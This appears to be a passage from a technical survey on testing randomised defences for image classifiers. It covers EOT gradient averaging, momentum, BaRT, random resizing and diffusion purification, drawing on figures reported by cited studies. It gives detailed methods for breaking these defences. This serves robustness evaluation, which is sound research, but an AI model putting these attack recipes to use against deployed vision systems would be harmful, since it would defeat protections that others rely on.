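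| Cat logit minus dog logit | Probability of cat | Averaged cross-entropy | Cross-entropy of averaged probabilities | Any loss on averaged logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.5% | 3% | 33% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 21% | 94% | 33% |
| −5 | 0.7% | 78% | 3% | 33% |

With averaged cross-entropy, most of the gradient comes from the third draw, where the attack already succeeds. Averaging probabilities puts nearly all the weight on the undecided draw, but the gradient almost vanishes if the model classifies every draw correctly with high confidence. Averaging the logits gives the draws equal weight and, with the margin loss, also avoids the softmax.

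Sitawarin and colleagues compared these objectives on a defence that applies a random chain of transformations to images from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. After 800 steps with 10 samples each, the attack reduced accuracy to 65.06% when it used averaged probabilities and to 58.26% when it used the margin of averaged logits. Cross-entropy on averaged logits did about as well as the margin, so the choice of what to average seems to matter more than the choice of loss. The defence averages probabilities, so these results show that the attack's objective doesn't have to match the defence's decision rule.

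### How many samples a step needs

Suppose that for one pixel the gradient has a mean of 0.1 over the draws and a standard deviation of 1. Averaging $n$ independent draws divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{n}$. If the average roughly follows a normal distribution, the chance that it has the right sign is

$$P(\text{right sign}) \approx \Phi\left(\frac{0.1\,\sqrt{n}}{1}\right)$$

| Samples | Chance of the right sign | Right moves minus wrong moves |
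|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 8% |
| 10 | 62% | 25% |
| 100 | 84% | 68% |

If every pixel were like this one, the last column would show the attack's progress per step relative to an exact gradient. The attack makes some progress even with one sample per step, so a long attack with few samples can still succeed. Reaching 95% of the exact gradient's progress would take about 270 samples, and halving the mean gradient would quadruple that number.

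The normal approximation can fail with few samples. Suppose the gradient is 10 in one draw out of a hundred and 0 in the rest. The mean is again 0.1 and the standard deviation about 1, but the average of ten samples is exactly zero 90% of the time. A saturated cross-entropy loss can produce gradients like this, so a tester should fix the logit scale before adding samples.

A tester can check how noisy the averaged gradient is without knowing the true gradient, by computing two independent $n$-sample averages at the same point and counting how often their signs agree. If each sign is right with probability $q$, they agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. If 73% of the signs agree, each average has the right sign 84% of the time. If 53% agree, that falls to 62%.

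The number of possible draws doesn't appear in the formula, so a huge set of transformations makes EOT difficult only if the gradients differ greatly from one draw to the next. Gaussian noise, for example, has infinitely many possible values, and averaging still works on it. *The art of defense* (2021) overlooks this when it defends a method that shuffles the order of up to 1,024 input points. It argues that 10 to 30 samples can't recover the true gradient because the chance of sampling the one order the defence will use is practically zero, but EOT doesn't require sampling that order.

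### More samples or more steps

The compute an attack needs is roughly proportional to the number of steps times the number of samples per step. Sitawarin and colleagues varied both when attacking their Imagenette defence, which has 89.04% clean accuracy. Two of their experiments used 200 steps with 10 samples, so the row for that setting has two results.

| Steps | Samples | Gradients computed | Averaged cross-entropy | Margin of averaged logits |
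|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 82.34% | 80.67% |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 74.81% | 70.67% |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 73.36%, 74.46% | 66.11%, 66.59% |
| 200 | 20 | 4,000 | 76.06% | 62.48% |
| 800 | 10 | 8,000 | 71.70% | 58.26% |

With the margin, going from 50 to 200 steps lowered accuracy by about 7 points per doubling, while doubling the samples lowered it by about 4. Beyond 200 steps, doubling either one had about the same effect, so it is better to increase the steps first. The repeated row also shows that differences of a point mean little. The published 95% intervals, of around half a point, cover the randomness in scoring a finished set of pictures but not in making them.

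Theory also favours using a fixed number of gradients for more steps rather than more samples per step. Sitawarin and colleagues cite a bound for smooth convex problems, in which the error after $T$ steps shrinks like $1/T + \sigma/\sqrt{T}$, where $\sigma$ measures the gradient noise. Averaging $n$ samples per step turns the second term into $\sigma/\sqrt{nT}$, which depends only on the total number of gradients, whereas the first term depends on the number of steps. However, attacks on neural networks are not convex problems, and using only the sign of each gradient discards some information. For the pixel with mean 0.1, a hundred small one-sample steps would end up on the right side about 79% of the time, compared with 84% for one large step with a hundred samples. This loss is small, and taking many steps lets the attack adjust its direction along the way.

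Samples do have a practical advantage, since a graphics card can process them in parallel until its memory is full. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that a transfer attack was much stronger with 5 samples than with 1. Using 10 added little strength, and it took far longer because the extra samples no longer ran efficiently in parallel. For query attacks, *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) found that the gains generally shrink as the number of averaged answers rises from 1 to 5 to 10.

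### Momentum and MIME

An attack can also reuse the gradients of earlier steps. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) adds a fading sum of past gradients to each new one, to steady the attack's direction and help it escape poor local maxima. The Momentum Iterative Method over Expectation, or MIME, combines this with EOT. Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, define its direction at step $k$ as

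$$g_k = \gamma\, g_{k-1} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla L(\theta_i)$$

They set $\gamma$ to 0.5 and $n$ to 10. If the true gradient stayed constant, the fading sum would reduce noise as much as taking $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$ times as many samples, which is 3 times as many at $\gamma = 0.5$ and 19 times at 0.9. In the one-pixel example, a $\gamma$ of 0.5 would raise the chance of the right sign from 62% to 71%. But the true gradient changes as the picture changes, so a larger $\gamma$ gives more weight to outdated directions.

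Rathbun and colleagues tested MIME on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031. BaRT applies a chain of random transformations. Trash is Treasure (TiT) uses one network to attack each input image and a second to classify the result. The table compares MIME with the stronger of Auto-PGD and the plain momentum attack, neither of which averages gradients.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Stronger attack without averaging | MIME |
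|---|---|---|---|
| BaRT, 1 transformation | 98.4% | 6.7% | 3.4% |
| BaRT, 5 transformations | 95.3% | 39.5% | 15.0% |
| BaRT, 10 transformations | 92.5% | 59.5% | 43.5% |
| TiT, convolutional network and transformer | 90.1% | 52.0% | 8.6% |
| TiT, two convolutional networks | 76.6% | 40.7% | 26.2% |

Averaging clearly helps, though MIME also computed 100 gradients per picture, compared with 10 for the plain momentum attack and 20 for Auto-PGD. The table has no row for EOT without momentum, so the experiment doesn't show how much momentum adds. The attack also wasn't at full strength, because its ten steps of 0.0031 only just add up to the budget and leave no room to correct a wrong step. A stronger run in the same paper left BaRT with 10 transformations at 23.2%.

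Sitawarin and colleagues give better evidence for momentum. When their attack used the margin of averaged logits and one other improvement, the accuracy of their Imagenette defence was 51% without momentum and 6% with a version of momentum that runs several values of $\gamma$ side by side. A single value also worked, but the best one varied with the dataset and the transformations. Their attack took more than a thousand steps to level off.

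### Reusing random draws

Sampling new transformations can take a lot of computation. For the solid objects, the researchers averaged over 40 poses at each step but rendered as few as 8 new ones, reusing the rest from the previous step. An attack that used the same transformations throughout could overfit to them, so the final score has to be measured on new ones.

Sitawarin and colleagues' defence applies its transformations in random order. Within each step, their attack used the same order for all $n$ samples but drew the other settings separately for each. This biases each gradient towards one order, but the next step uses another. With averaged cross-entropy, accuracy fell from 70.79% to 51.44%, and the computation was faster because the transformations could run in batches.

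The paper attributes the gain to lower variance, which fell from 0.97 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 means pure noise. By that measure the useful signal doubled, which should have about the same effect as doubling the samples. In the paper's other experiments, doubling the samples never produced a drop close to 19 points, so lower variance is probably not the whole explanation. In the table of steps and samples, the margin attack shared the order but the averaged cross-entropy attack did not, so part of the gap between their columns comes from sharing the order rather than from the objective.

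### How EOT fails

A plot of robust accuracy against the number of samples helps to tell one failure from another. The tester should keep the number of steps fixed, score every attack on new draws, and plot one curve for the real defence and another for the tester's simulation of it.

| Problem | Shape of the plot | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Too few samples | Both curves still falling at the right-hand edge | Add samples and steps |
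| Wrong distribution | Simulation falls, real defence levels off much higher | Use the defence's own code to draw $\theta$ |
| Poor gradients | Both curves high and nearly flat | Compare with exact gradients, or try a very large budget |
| No common perturbation | Both curves high and nearly flat | Attack single draws with the seed fixed |

*DRIFT* (2025) tested its random defence against attacks that averaged gradients over 5, 10 and 20 samples. Going from 10 to 20 samples lowered accuracy by only 1.06 points at a budget of 1/255, but by 6.34 points at 8/255, where going from 5 to 10 had lowered it even more. Because accuracy at 8/255 was still falling, the 20-sample figure probably still overstates the defence's robustness.

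If an attack samples transformations from a different distribution than the defence uses, taking more samples only gives a more accurate estimate of the wrong gradient. For example, a perturbation optimised for zooms from 1 to 1.2 may not work against a defence that uses zooms from 0.8 to 1.

A bad stand-in for a transformation can produce poor gradients. Sitawarin and colleagues used EOT with three kinds of gradient to attack a BaRT model made only of differentiable transformations. The model's accuracy under attack was 26% with exact gradients, 41% with the identity as a stand-in for every transformation, and 65% with neural networks trained to imitate most of them. Each output pixel in those networks could depend only on input pixels less than 11 places away, so the networks could not imitate a crop that moves pixels much further. This is a good reason to use BPDA only for the steps that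 need it. MIME's published formula takes the gradient at the transformed image and applies it directly to the original, which amounts to using the identity as a stand-in for every transformation.

A flat curve can also be harmless. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) found EOT no stronger than plain PGD on its random defence and concluded that gradients from a single random draw were reliable. This is plausible, since the gradient attacks also beat Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. But the averaged cross-entropy attack on the Imagenette defence had an equally flat curve, with accuracy between 73% and 76% for 5 to 20 samples, even though a better attack reduced the model's accuracy to 6%.

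Sometimes no single perturbation works for most draws. In the extreme case, a defence that replaces every pixel with a random value leaves the attacker nothing to control, though it also makes the classifier useless. A less extreme defence might reverse the effect of a pixel in half of its draws. If $d$ is the change to that pixel, suppose the margin loss is

$$10d - 0.1 \ \text{ in half the draws}, \qquad -10d - 0.1 \ \text{ in the other half}$$

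The average is −0.1 whatever the attacker does, so EOT with the margin loss has a zero gradient. But raising the pixel by 8/255 makes the first loss 0.21, which fools the defence in half of its draws, and an attacker who can try repeatedly will soon succeed. Averaged cross-entropy would find this change from a random start, because it gives more weight to the draws where the attack is already doing better. If one wrong answer is enough for the attacker, the tester should run EOT with both losses, also attack single draws, and keep whichever picture fools the defence most often.

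## Testing defences that transform the input at random

The usual argument for transforming the input at random is that one perturbation can't work against so many possible transformations. Several published defences relied on this argument until other researchers attacked them with newly drawn random transformations, better gradients and enough steps.

### Random resizing and padding

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, put two random steps in front of an unchanged ImageNet classifier that takes pictures 299 pixels wide. The defence picks a new width $r$ between 299 and 330, resizes the picture to $r$ by $r$ pixels, places it at random on a square 331 pixels wide, and fills the rest with zeros. A picture of width $r$ fits in $(332-r)^2$ positions, so the number of possible patterns is

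$$\sum_{r=299}^{330}(332-r)^2 = 12{,}528$$

On pictures that Inception v3 had classified correctly, the defence lowered accuracy only from 100% to 97.3%.

Xie and colleagues tested three attackers. One ignored the defence, one attacked a single fixed pattern, and one attacked 21 fixed patterns at once. The 21 patterns came from placing images of five sizes in the corners and the centre. The table shows Inception v3's accuracy. The one-step attack had a perturbation budget of 10/255, while DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner searched for the smallest perturbation that fools the model.

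| Attack | Attacker ignores the defence | Attacks 1 pattern | Attacks 21 patterns | Same pictures, scored on those 21 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% | 30.4% |
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 0.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% | 0.6% |

The last column shows why the defence looked strong. The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on almost all of the 21 patterns it was built on but failed on most newly drawn patterns, so it had overfitted. The single gradient step worked about as well on new patterns as on the original 21, but it was too weak to succeed reliably even on those.

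EOT needs only a few patterns per step, provided it draws new ones each time, so it doesn't have to attack all 12,528 patterns, which Xie and colleagues called "computationally impossible". With EOT, Athalye and colleagues reduced the defence's accuracy to 0% at a budget of 0.031, slightly smaller than 10/255, and made the classifier give their chosen wrong class for every picture. They counted an attack as successful only if the defence got the picture wrong on all ten random draws, so lucky draws can't explain the result.

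An experiment in the original paper suggests that the number of patterns was not the main obstacle to attacks. Xie and colleagues reduced the defence to four patterns that differ only by a one-pixel shift, attacked three of them and tested on the fourth. Accuracy was still 97.2% under DeepFool and 70.2% under Carlini–Wagner. Both attacks stop close to the decision boundary, where almost any disturbance can undo them.

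The defence also came second of 107 in a 2017 competition. It scored 0.924 when combined with an adversarially trained network and averaged over 30 draws, while that network alone scored 0.773. But Sitawarin and colleagues point out that its developers hadn't tested it against an attacker with full knowledge of the transformations.

### Random transformations in segmentation

A segmentation network labels every pixel of a picture. In *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017) studied Deeplab v2, a segmentation network that processes each picture at half, three-quarters and full size. They attacked each size separately and then all three together, with a budget of 8/255. The table shows how much of its performance on unaltered pictures the network kept under each attack, measured by the overlap between predicted and true regions.

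| Size attacked | Tested at half size | Tested at three-quarters | Tested at full size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 18.0% | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| Three-quarters | 92.0% | 17.9% | 79.0% |
| Full | 96.9% | 89.9% | 15.5% |
| All three together | 20.0% | 20.4% | 16.8% |

A perturbation made for one size had little effect at the others, but a single perturbation made for all three sizes was almost as damaging as a separate one for each.

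Arnab and colleagues then tried four random transformations in front of the network: JPEG compression at a quality between 50 and 100, Gaussian blur, random changes of colour, and conversion to grey with random weights for the three colour channels. All four helped against an attack that ignored them, and JPEG and blur helped the most. Performance on clean images changed by about 2% at most.

They repeated the attack with gradients averaged over 10 random draws, using the identity as a stand-in for JPEG's rounding. The colour changes and the grey conversion then gave no protection, and JPEG and blur gave only a marginal gain. The attack took only ten steps of 1/255 within a budget of 8/255, so a longer attack might have removed that gain too.

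### The Barrage of Random Transforms

Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) proposed combining many weak transformations into one strong defence, BaRT, in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*. BaRT makes several copies of a picture. For each copy, it picks several transformations at random, gives each a random strength and applies them in random order. A network trained on transformed pictures then classifies each copy, and a majority vote determines the final label.

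Sitawarin and colleagues later built a similar defence from 33 transformations, 21 of them taken from BaRT. They sort these into seven groups:

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 7 | Gaussian noise, random black or white pixels, an erased box |
| Blur | 4 | Gaussian, median and motion blur |
| Colour | 8 | Noise added in another colour space, partial conversion to grey |
| Edge detection | 2 | Laplacian and Sobel filters |
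| Lossy compression | 3 | JPEG, fewer colour levels, random removal of frequencies |
| Geometry | 5 | Cropping, flipping, swirling |
| Style | 4 | Sharpening, changes of contrast, partial inversion of brightness |

Drawing 10 transformations in order from a pool of 21 gives more than a trillion possible chains, even before the strengths vary.

Raff and colleagues claimed that their defence was up to 24 times as accurate as earlier work when attacked on ImageNet, and that it gave some protection at budgets as large as 32/255. An automatically generated summary on NVIDIA's developer site gives the top-5 accuracy under attack as 57.1%, which would put the earlier figure at about 2.4%. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the five highest-scoring ones. According to the same summary, the researchers averaged gradients over up to 40 draws in their tests, and targeted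 attacks never succeeded against chains of 10 transformations.

These tests were adaptive, since the attack used both EOT and BPDA, but the approximations used for BPDA were weak. Raff and colleagues trained a small neural network to imitate each transformation and backpropagated through those networks, even for transformations that have exact gradients.

BaRT's original code and weights aren't public, so Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the defence for Imagenette with chains of 10 transformations. They attacked it using 40 steps of PGD with averaged gradients and a budget of 16/255, and varied only how they computed the gradients.

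| Gradients used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 88.10% |
| Trained networks for most transformations | 52.32% |
| Identity for every transformation | 36.49% |
| Exact gradients where they exist, trained networks elsewhere | 25.24% |

The trained networks did worse than the identity here too, probably not only because they couldn't imitate large crops. Their mean squared error was below 0.01 per pixel, but that still allows a typical error of 0.1, or about 25/255, which is more than the attacker's whole budget. They had also trained only on untransformed pictures, whereas in a chain most of them received pictures that earlier steps had altered.

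Errors also build up along a chain. Suppose ten stand-ins each give a pixel's slope the right sign 90% of the time, independently. The chain rule multiplies the ten slopes, and the product has the right sign with probability

$$\frac{1 + (2 \times 0.9 - 1)^{10}}{2} \approx 55\%$$

The attack would then be only slightly better than guessing.

The 52.32% and the original 57.1% are not comparable, because the first is ordinary accuracy with ten classes and the second is top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. The experiment shows that the original testing method was poor, but it does not show how robust the original model is. Even the 25.24% may be too high, since the attack had only 40 steps.

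### A tuned defence and a stronger attack

BaRT might have failed only because its developers chose the wrong transformations or strengths. To check this, Sitawarin and colleagues looked for the best settings with Bayesian optimisation, a search that uses the results so far to decide which settings to try next. Each trial meant training a network and attacking it. They used only transformations with usable gradients, replacing the rounding in JPEG and colour reduction with

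$$\text{round}(x) + (x - \text{round}(x))^3$$

This function still jumps at the midpoint between whole numbers, for example from 0.125 to 0.875 at 0.5. Between jumps, its slope is positive almost everywhere, which is the right sign for PGD.

The new attack combines the margin of averaged logits, a shared order of transformations within each step, and momentum. The classifier is a residual network, in which each block of layers has a connection that bypasses it. The attack also halves the part of the gradient that comes through the blocks, because the part that bypasses them tends to agree more from one random draw of transformations to the next. In a comparison at 800 steps without momentum, this change alone lowered accuracy on Imagenette from 58.26% to 51.68%. Three other techniques for making attacks transfer better raised accuracy instead.

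| Attack | Imagenette, budget 16/255 | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.04% | 81.12% |
| AutoAttack with 10 draws averaged | 85.46% | 61.13% |
| EOT with averaged cross-entropy | 70.79% | 33.83% |
| New attack | 6.34% | 29.91% |

Testing the Imagenette defence with AutoAttack alone would have overstated its robustness by 79 points. Each attack in AutoAttack usually stops at the first mistake, which doesn't suit a random defence. AutoAttack's mode for random models did even worse, leaving measured robustness at 88.62%. Counting a picture as broken if the defence misclassified it even once during the standard attack still gave 77.34%.

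Momentum seems to have contributed the most, because the attack still reached 23% with momentum but without the new loss, compared with 51% without momentum.

On CIFAR-10, the new attack improved on EOT by only four points, and the defence kept much of its accuracy. The budget was half as large, which probably explains part of the difference. The defence also lowered clean accuracy by 14 points, about as much as adversarial training does.

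Sitawarin and colleagues then added adversarial training to the tuned defence, generating the training examples with 50 steps of their new attack:

| Model | Imagenette, clean | Imagenette, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 95.41% | 0% | 95.10% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 78.25% | 37.10% | 81.90% | 45.30% |
| TRADES | 87.43% | 33.19% | 81.26% | 46.89% |
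| Random transformations | 89.04% | 6.34% | 81.12% | 29.91% |
| Random transformations with adversarial training | 88.83% | 8.68% | 80.69% | 41.30% |

On Imagenette, the extra training gained about two points. Sitawarin and colleagues attribute the small gain to the training attack, which produces only weak examples in 50 steps. They did not try training with a thousand steps because it required too much computation.

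On CIFAR-10, the extra training improved the defence by 11 points but still left it four points below ordinary adversarial training with no random transformations. The test used 1,000 pictures, so chance could account for that gap. Even so, the table contains no evidence that the transformations add anything to adversarial training.

### Ordinary PGD with enough steps

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues asked in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022) whether testers had needed EOT at all. They repeated the attacks on five defences that earlier researchers had broken with averaged gradients, but used only one gradient per step. They could change the number of steps and the step size. The table shows the gradients computed per picture and the attack's success rate.

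| Defence | Gradients, with averaging | Success | Gradients, without averaging | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Xie and colleagues | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Dhillon and colleagues | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 100,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Roth and colleagues | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

An attack that takes many small steps averages out much of the randomness without any extra procedure. For random resizing and padding, 200 gradients were enough, although the defence's developers had described the computation as impossible.

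The table doesn't show that averaging wastes computation, because nobody had tried to reduce the computation used by the original attacks. Gao and colleagues made a fairer comparison on a defence that rotates each picture by a random angle of up to 90° in either direction. They allowed 50 gradients per picture, used either in ten steps that each averaged five random draws or in fifty steps of one draw each. Both untargeted attacks succeeded on every picture, and both targeted attacks succeeded on 99.0%. These rates are so high that the test could hardly have shown an advantage for either method.

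A tester can therefore start with a long run of plain PGD, which needs no special code. If this breaks the defence, the test is finished. Otherwise, the tester still has to try averaging, because some defences are random enough to need it. Gao and colleagues count BaRT among these.

### When the model learns to tolerate the transformations

A heavily random defence makes pictures hard to recognise, so its developers usually train the classifier on transformed pictures until it can cope. Gao and colleagues argue that this training removes the protection. Suppose the classifier $F$ becomes completely tolerant, giving the same answer for every input $x$ and every random setting $\theta$:

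$$F(t(x;\theta)) = F(x)$$

If the random transformation never changes the classifier's answer on any input, an adversarial example that fools the undefended classifier also fools the defended one, whichever transformation is drawn.

They illustrate the argument with a classifier that sees one number. Inputs of the two classes follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +1 and −1, and the classifier answers by the sign. The attacker can move each input by up to $\epsilon$ towards the other class. The defence adds a random number with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Retraining then moves the classifier's threshold from 0 to 1 to make up for the average shift, which gives these accuracies under attack:

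$$\text{undefended: } \Phi(1-\epsilon), \qquad \text{defended and retrained: } \Phi\left(\frac{1-\epsilon}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right)$$

Finally, the defence takes a majority vote over many draws. The vote cancels out the randomness, so the defence gives the same answers as the original classifier.

Gao and colleagues measure robustness as the share of correctly classified inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. The table gives this share for $\sigma = 1$, along with ordinary robust accuracy, which is calculated over all inputs.

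| Version | Clean accuracy | Correct inputs that stay correct, budget 0.5 | Robust accuracy, budget 0.5 | Robust accuracy, budget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% | 15.9% |
| Random number added | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% | 28.9% |
| Then retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% | 24.0% |
| Then a vote over many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% | 15.9% |

By Gao and colleagues' measure, the defence adds 3.5 points at a budget of 0.5, and retraining and voting remove that gain. Ordinary robust accuracy instead falls when the defence introduces the random number, then recovers as the classifier learns to tolerate it. The random number causes many inputs near the threshold to be misclassified before any attack. The inputs that remain correct lie further from the threshold on average, so a larger share of them survive the attack.

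At a budget of 2, both measures support the argument. The attack now fools the undefended classifier on most inputs, and a random push is more likely to correct a classification than to spoil it. Strong attacks also fool undefended image classifiers on most inputs, leaving their accuracy close to zero, so the trade-off could well apply to them. The comparison is loose, though, because a change of 2 turns a typical member of one class into a typical member of the other, which a fair perturbation budget wouldn't allow.

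The argument also holds only if the network tolerates the transformation on every input, and training provides that tolerance mainly on pictures like those in the training set. The networks that Xie and colleagues used were almost fully tolerant of resizing on clean pictures, yet the same resizing defeated nearly every Carlini–Wagner example made without accounting for it. Arnab and colleagues also found their network more sensitive to transformations on adversarial pictures than on clean ones. High accuracy on clean pictures therefore doesn't prove that a random defence has stopped working. However, Gao and colleagues report that robustness fell on real image datasets when they trained models on transformed pictures, which is better evidence for the trade-off than the one-number example.

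Voting has no effect in the example because the classifier's boundary is already as simple as possible. A real network's boundary may have small pockets of wrong answers that averaging can smooth away, and randomised smoothing relies on this.

### The defenders' replies

Some defenders object that attackers declare success too early. *Stochastic Security* (2020) proposes a defence that cleans each picture with many small random steps, and it defines the classifier to be tested as the average over all draws:

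$$F(x) = \mathbb{E}_{T}\big[f(T(x))\big]$$

Here $T(x)$ is the picture after the random cleaning and $f$ gives the logits. The paper argues that testers who use one draw, or the usual 10 to 30, may count an attack as successful when the full average would classify the picture correctly. The objection is fair if the deployed service uses the full average. But the full average is a fixed classifier, so any robustness it has can't come from the attacker being unable to predict the next draw. The objection also doesn't help random resizing, which failed on all ten draws.

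Defenders also often reply that an attack would take too much computation. The summary on NVIDIA's site describes the computation needed to attack BaRT as prohibitive. Sitawarin and colleagues' attack uses 10 draws per step for more than a thousand steps, which requires over 10,000 gradients per picture, and a university group ran it on 1,000 pictures. Athalye and colleagues reject the reply in principle, arguing that a defence that takes ten times as long to break is no more robust.

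Rathbun and colleagues object that the strongest attack works only on differentiable transformations, whereas the original BaRT includes others. This is a real gap in the evidence from the attack that reached 6%, but the objection doesn't apply to the earlier test, which used exact gradients wherever they existed and reduced a nearly complete version of BaRT to 25%. They also call BaRT one of the few defences that has kept some robustness, citing 29% on CIFAR-10 under a customised attack. That figure seems to be the 29.91% of Sitawarin and colleagues' tuned defence, a different system.

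The evidence for random defences is stronger when attackers can only send queries. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) found these defences "quite resistant" to attacks that use only scores or labels. In a talk on the 2022 paper, Gao also accepted that they make black-box attacks harder. The evidence therefore better supports the claim that random defences increase the number of queries an attack needs than the claim that they provide white-box robustness.

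Stronger randomness, the obvious way to improve these defences, makes it harder for a model to fit its data, according to *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Decoupled Visual Representation Masking* (2024). The paper is itself about a defence, but it concedes that attackers can easily break most random defences by averaging gradients. Tramèr and colleagues concluded from one of their case studies that defences "rarely benefit" from randomness added without a principled reason. Gao suggests using randomness so that each draw gives the attacker a separate problem whose solution doesn't carry over to the next, for example by classifying independent patches of the picture.

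The experience with BaRT also applies to newer defences such as DRIFT, published in 2025, whose accuracy was still falling at 20 draws per step. A tester could estimate DRIFT's accuracy more reliably by attacking it with exact gradients where they exist, averaged logits, momentum and a thousand or more steps.

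## Testing purification by a diffusion model

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates pictures by removing noise in many small steps. The defence adds noise to the input and then uses the model to remove it, in the hope that an adversarial perturbation will disappear along with the noise. An ordinary classifier then labels the cleaned picture. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) proposed the best-known version, DiffPure, which most later tests attack.

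### Adding noise and removing it

To add noise, the defence mixes the submitted picture $x'$ with Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$, drawn separately for every pixel value with a standard deviation of 1:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\;x' + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon$$

$\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 over a schedule that usually has 1,000 steps. In its main CIFAR-10 test, DiffPure stops adding noise at step 100, where the usual schedule has multiplied the picture by 0.95 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. Diffusion models normally use pixel values from −1 to 1, so a budget of 8/255 becomes 0.063. The noise's standard deviation is therefore about five times the largest perturbation allowed at each pixel.

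The reverse process goes back through the same steps. At each one, the network estimates the noise $\hat\varepsilon$ in the current picture. The defence subtracts a little of that estimate, rescales the result, and usually adds a smaller amount of fresh noise $z$:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}\;\hat\varepsilon(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

Here $\beta_t$ is the variance of the noise that step $t$ of the schedule adds, and $\sigma_t$ is the size of the fresh noise.

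Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, and too much destroys the content the classifier needs. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) varied the amount of noise from 30 to 300 steps. Clean accuracy fell steadily, while robust accuracy rose until about step 200 and then fell. At step 300, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.78 and the image keeps only 63% of its contrast.

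Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise never moves the distributions of clean and adversarial pictures further apart, but they don't prove how close together it brings them. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by the full budget still has a length of about 3.3 at step 100, which is ten standard deviations of the noise in that direction. A detector given the perturbation could therefore almost always determine whether it was present. The denoising steps have to remove most of the perturbation, and the theorem doesn't cover those steps.

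### Why early tests used approximate gradients

A white-box attack has to backpropagate through every denoising step, and each step runs a deep network. Ordinary backpropagation keeps all the intermediate results in memory until it needs them. Lee and Kim could fit at most 20 steps into 40 GB for images 32 pixels wide. For images 256 pixels wide, *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that five steps take up to 25 GB.

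Many early tests used BPDA to avoid differentiating through the purifier, treating the whole purifier as the identity in the backward pass. This approximation works well for JPEG compression, but *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* shows that diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes even to clean images, so it works poorly for them.

Training a network to imitate the purifier has not worked well either. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an attempt that took about 2,000 GPU hours. Accuracy on 100 pictures was 69% under the resulting attack, higher than without any attack.

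### Four ways to handle the chain

**The adjoint method** avoids storing the intermediate pictures by recomputing them backwards from the final one. Nie and colleagues used it to test DiffPure. In theory it gives the exact gradient, but in practice the recomputed pictures drift from the originals, so the attack computes its gradients at the wrong pictures. Suppose each step shrinks a value by 10%. The first step takes 1 to 0.9, and a simple solver running backwards adds 10% of 0.9 and gets 0.99. After 100 steps forwards and 100 back, it arrives at 0.37 instead of 1. With 1,000 steps of 1% it arrives at 0.90, so smaller steps reduce the error but don't remove it.

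Lee and Kim found a clear case of this in SODEF, another defence that solves a differential equation. Its classifier had 53.69% robust accuracy without the defence. With the defence, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 57.76% when the attack used adjoint gradients but 49.28% when it used exact ones, so the defence had made the classifier less robust.

**A surrogate chain** removes the same total amount of noise in fewer steps, for example five instead of 100, and ordinary backpropagation works on it. Lee and Kim proposed it for cases where the full chain doesn't fit in memory. The attack loses some strength because the gradient is computed for a slightly different purifier. Adding steps to the surrogate usually made their attack a little stronger.

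**Gradient checkpointing** gives the exact gradient. The attack runs the chain once and stores only the picture after each step, which takes little memory. It then works backwards, rerunning one step at a time, backpropagating through it and discarding its intermediate values. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) was the first to attack diffusion purifiers this way. Du, Hill and Cai (2026) report in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* that checkpointing roughly doubles the computing time. Their gradients matched those of ordinary backpropagation to within about one part in a million.

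Checkpointing gives the exact gradient only if the rerun matches the original step. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found faults in all the earlier implementations they examined. For instance, a common software library rounds the times at which it calls the network, so a rerun that doesn't account for the rounding uses slightly different times. Some code also left out part of the gradient for "guided" purifiers, which pull the cleaned picture back towards the submitted one.

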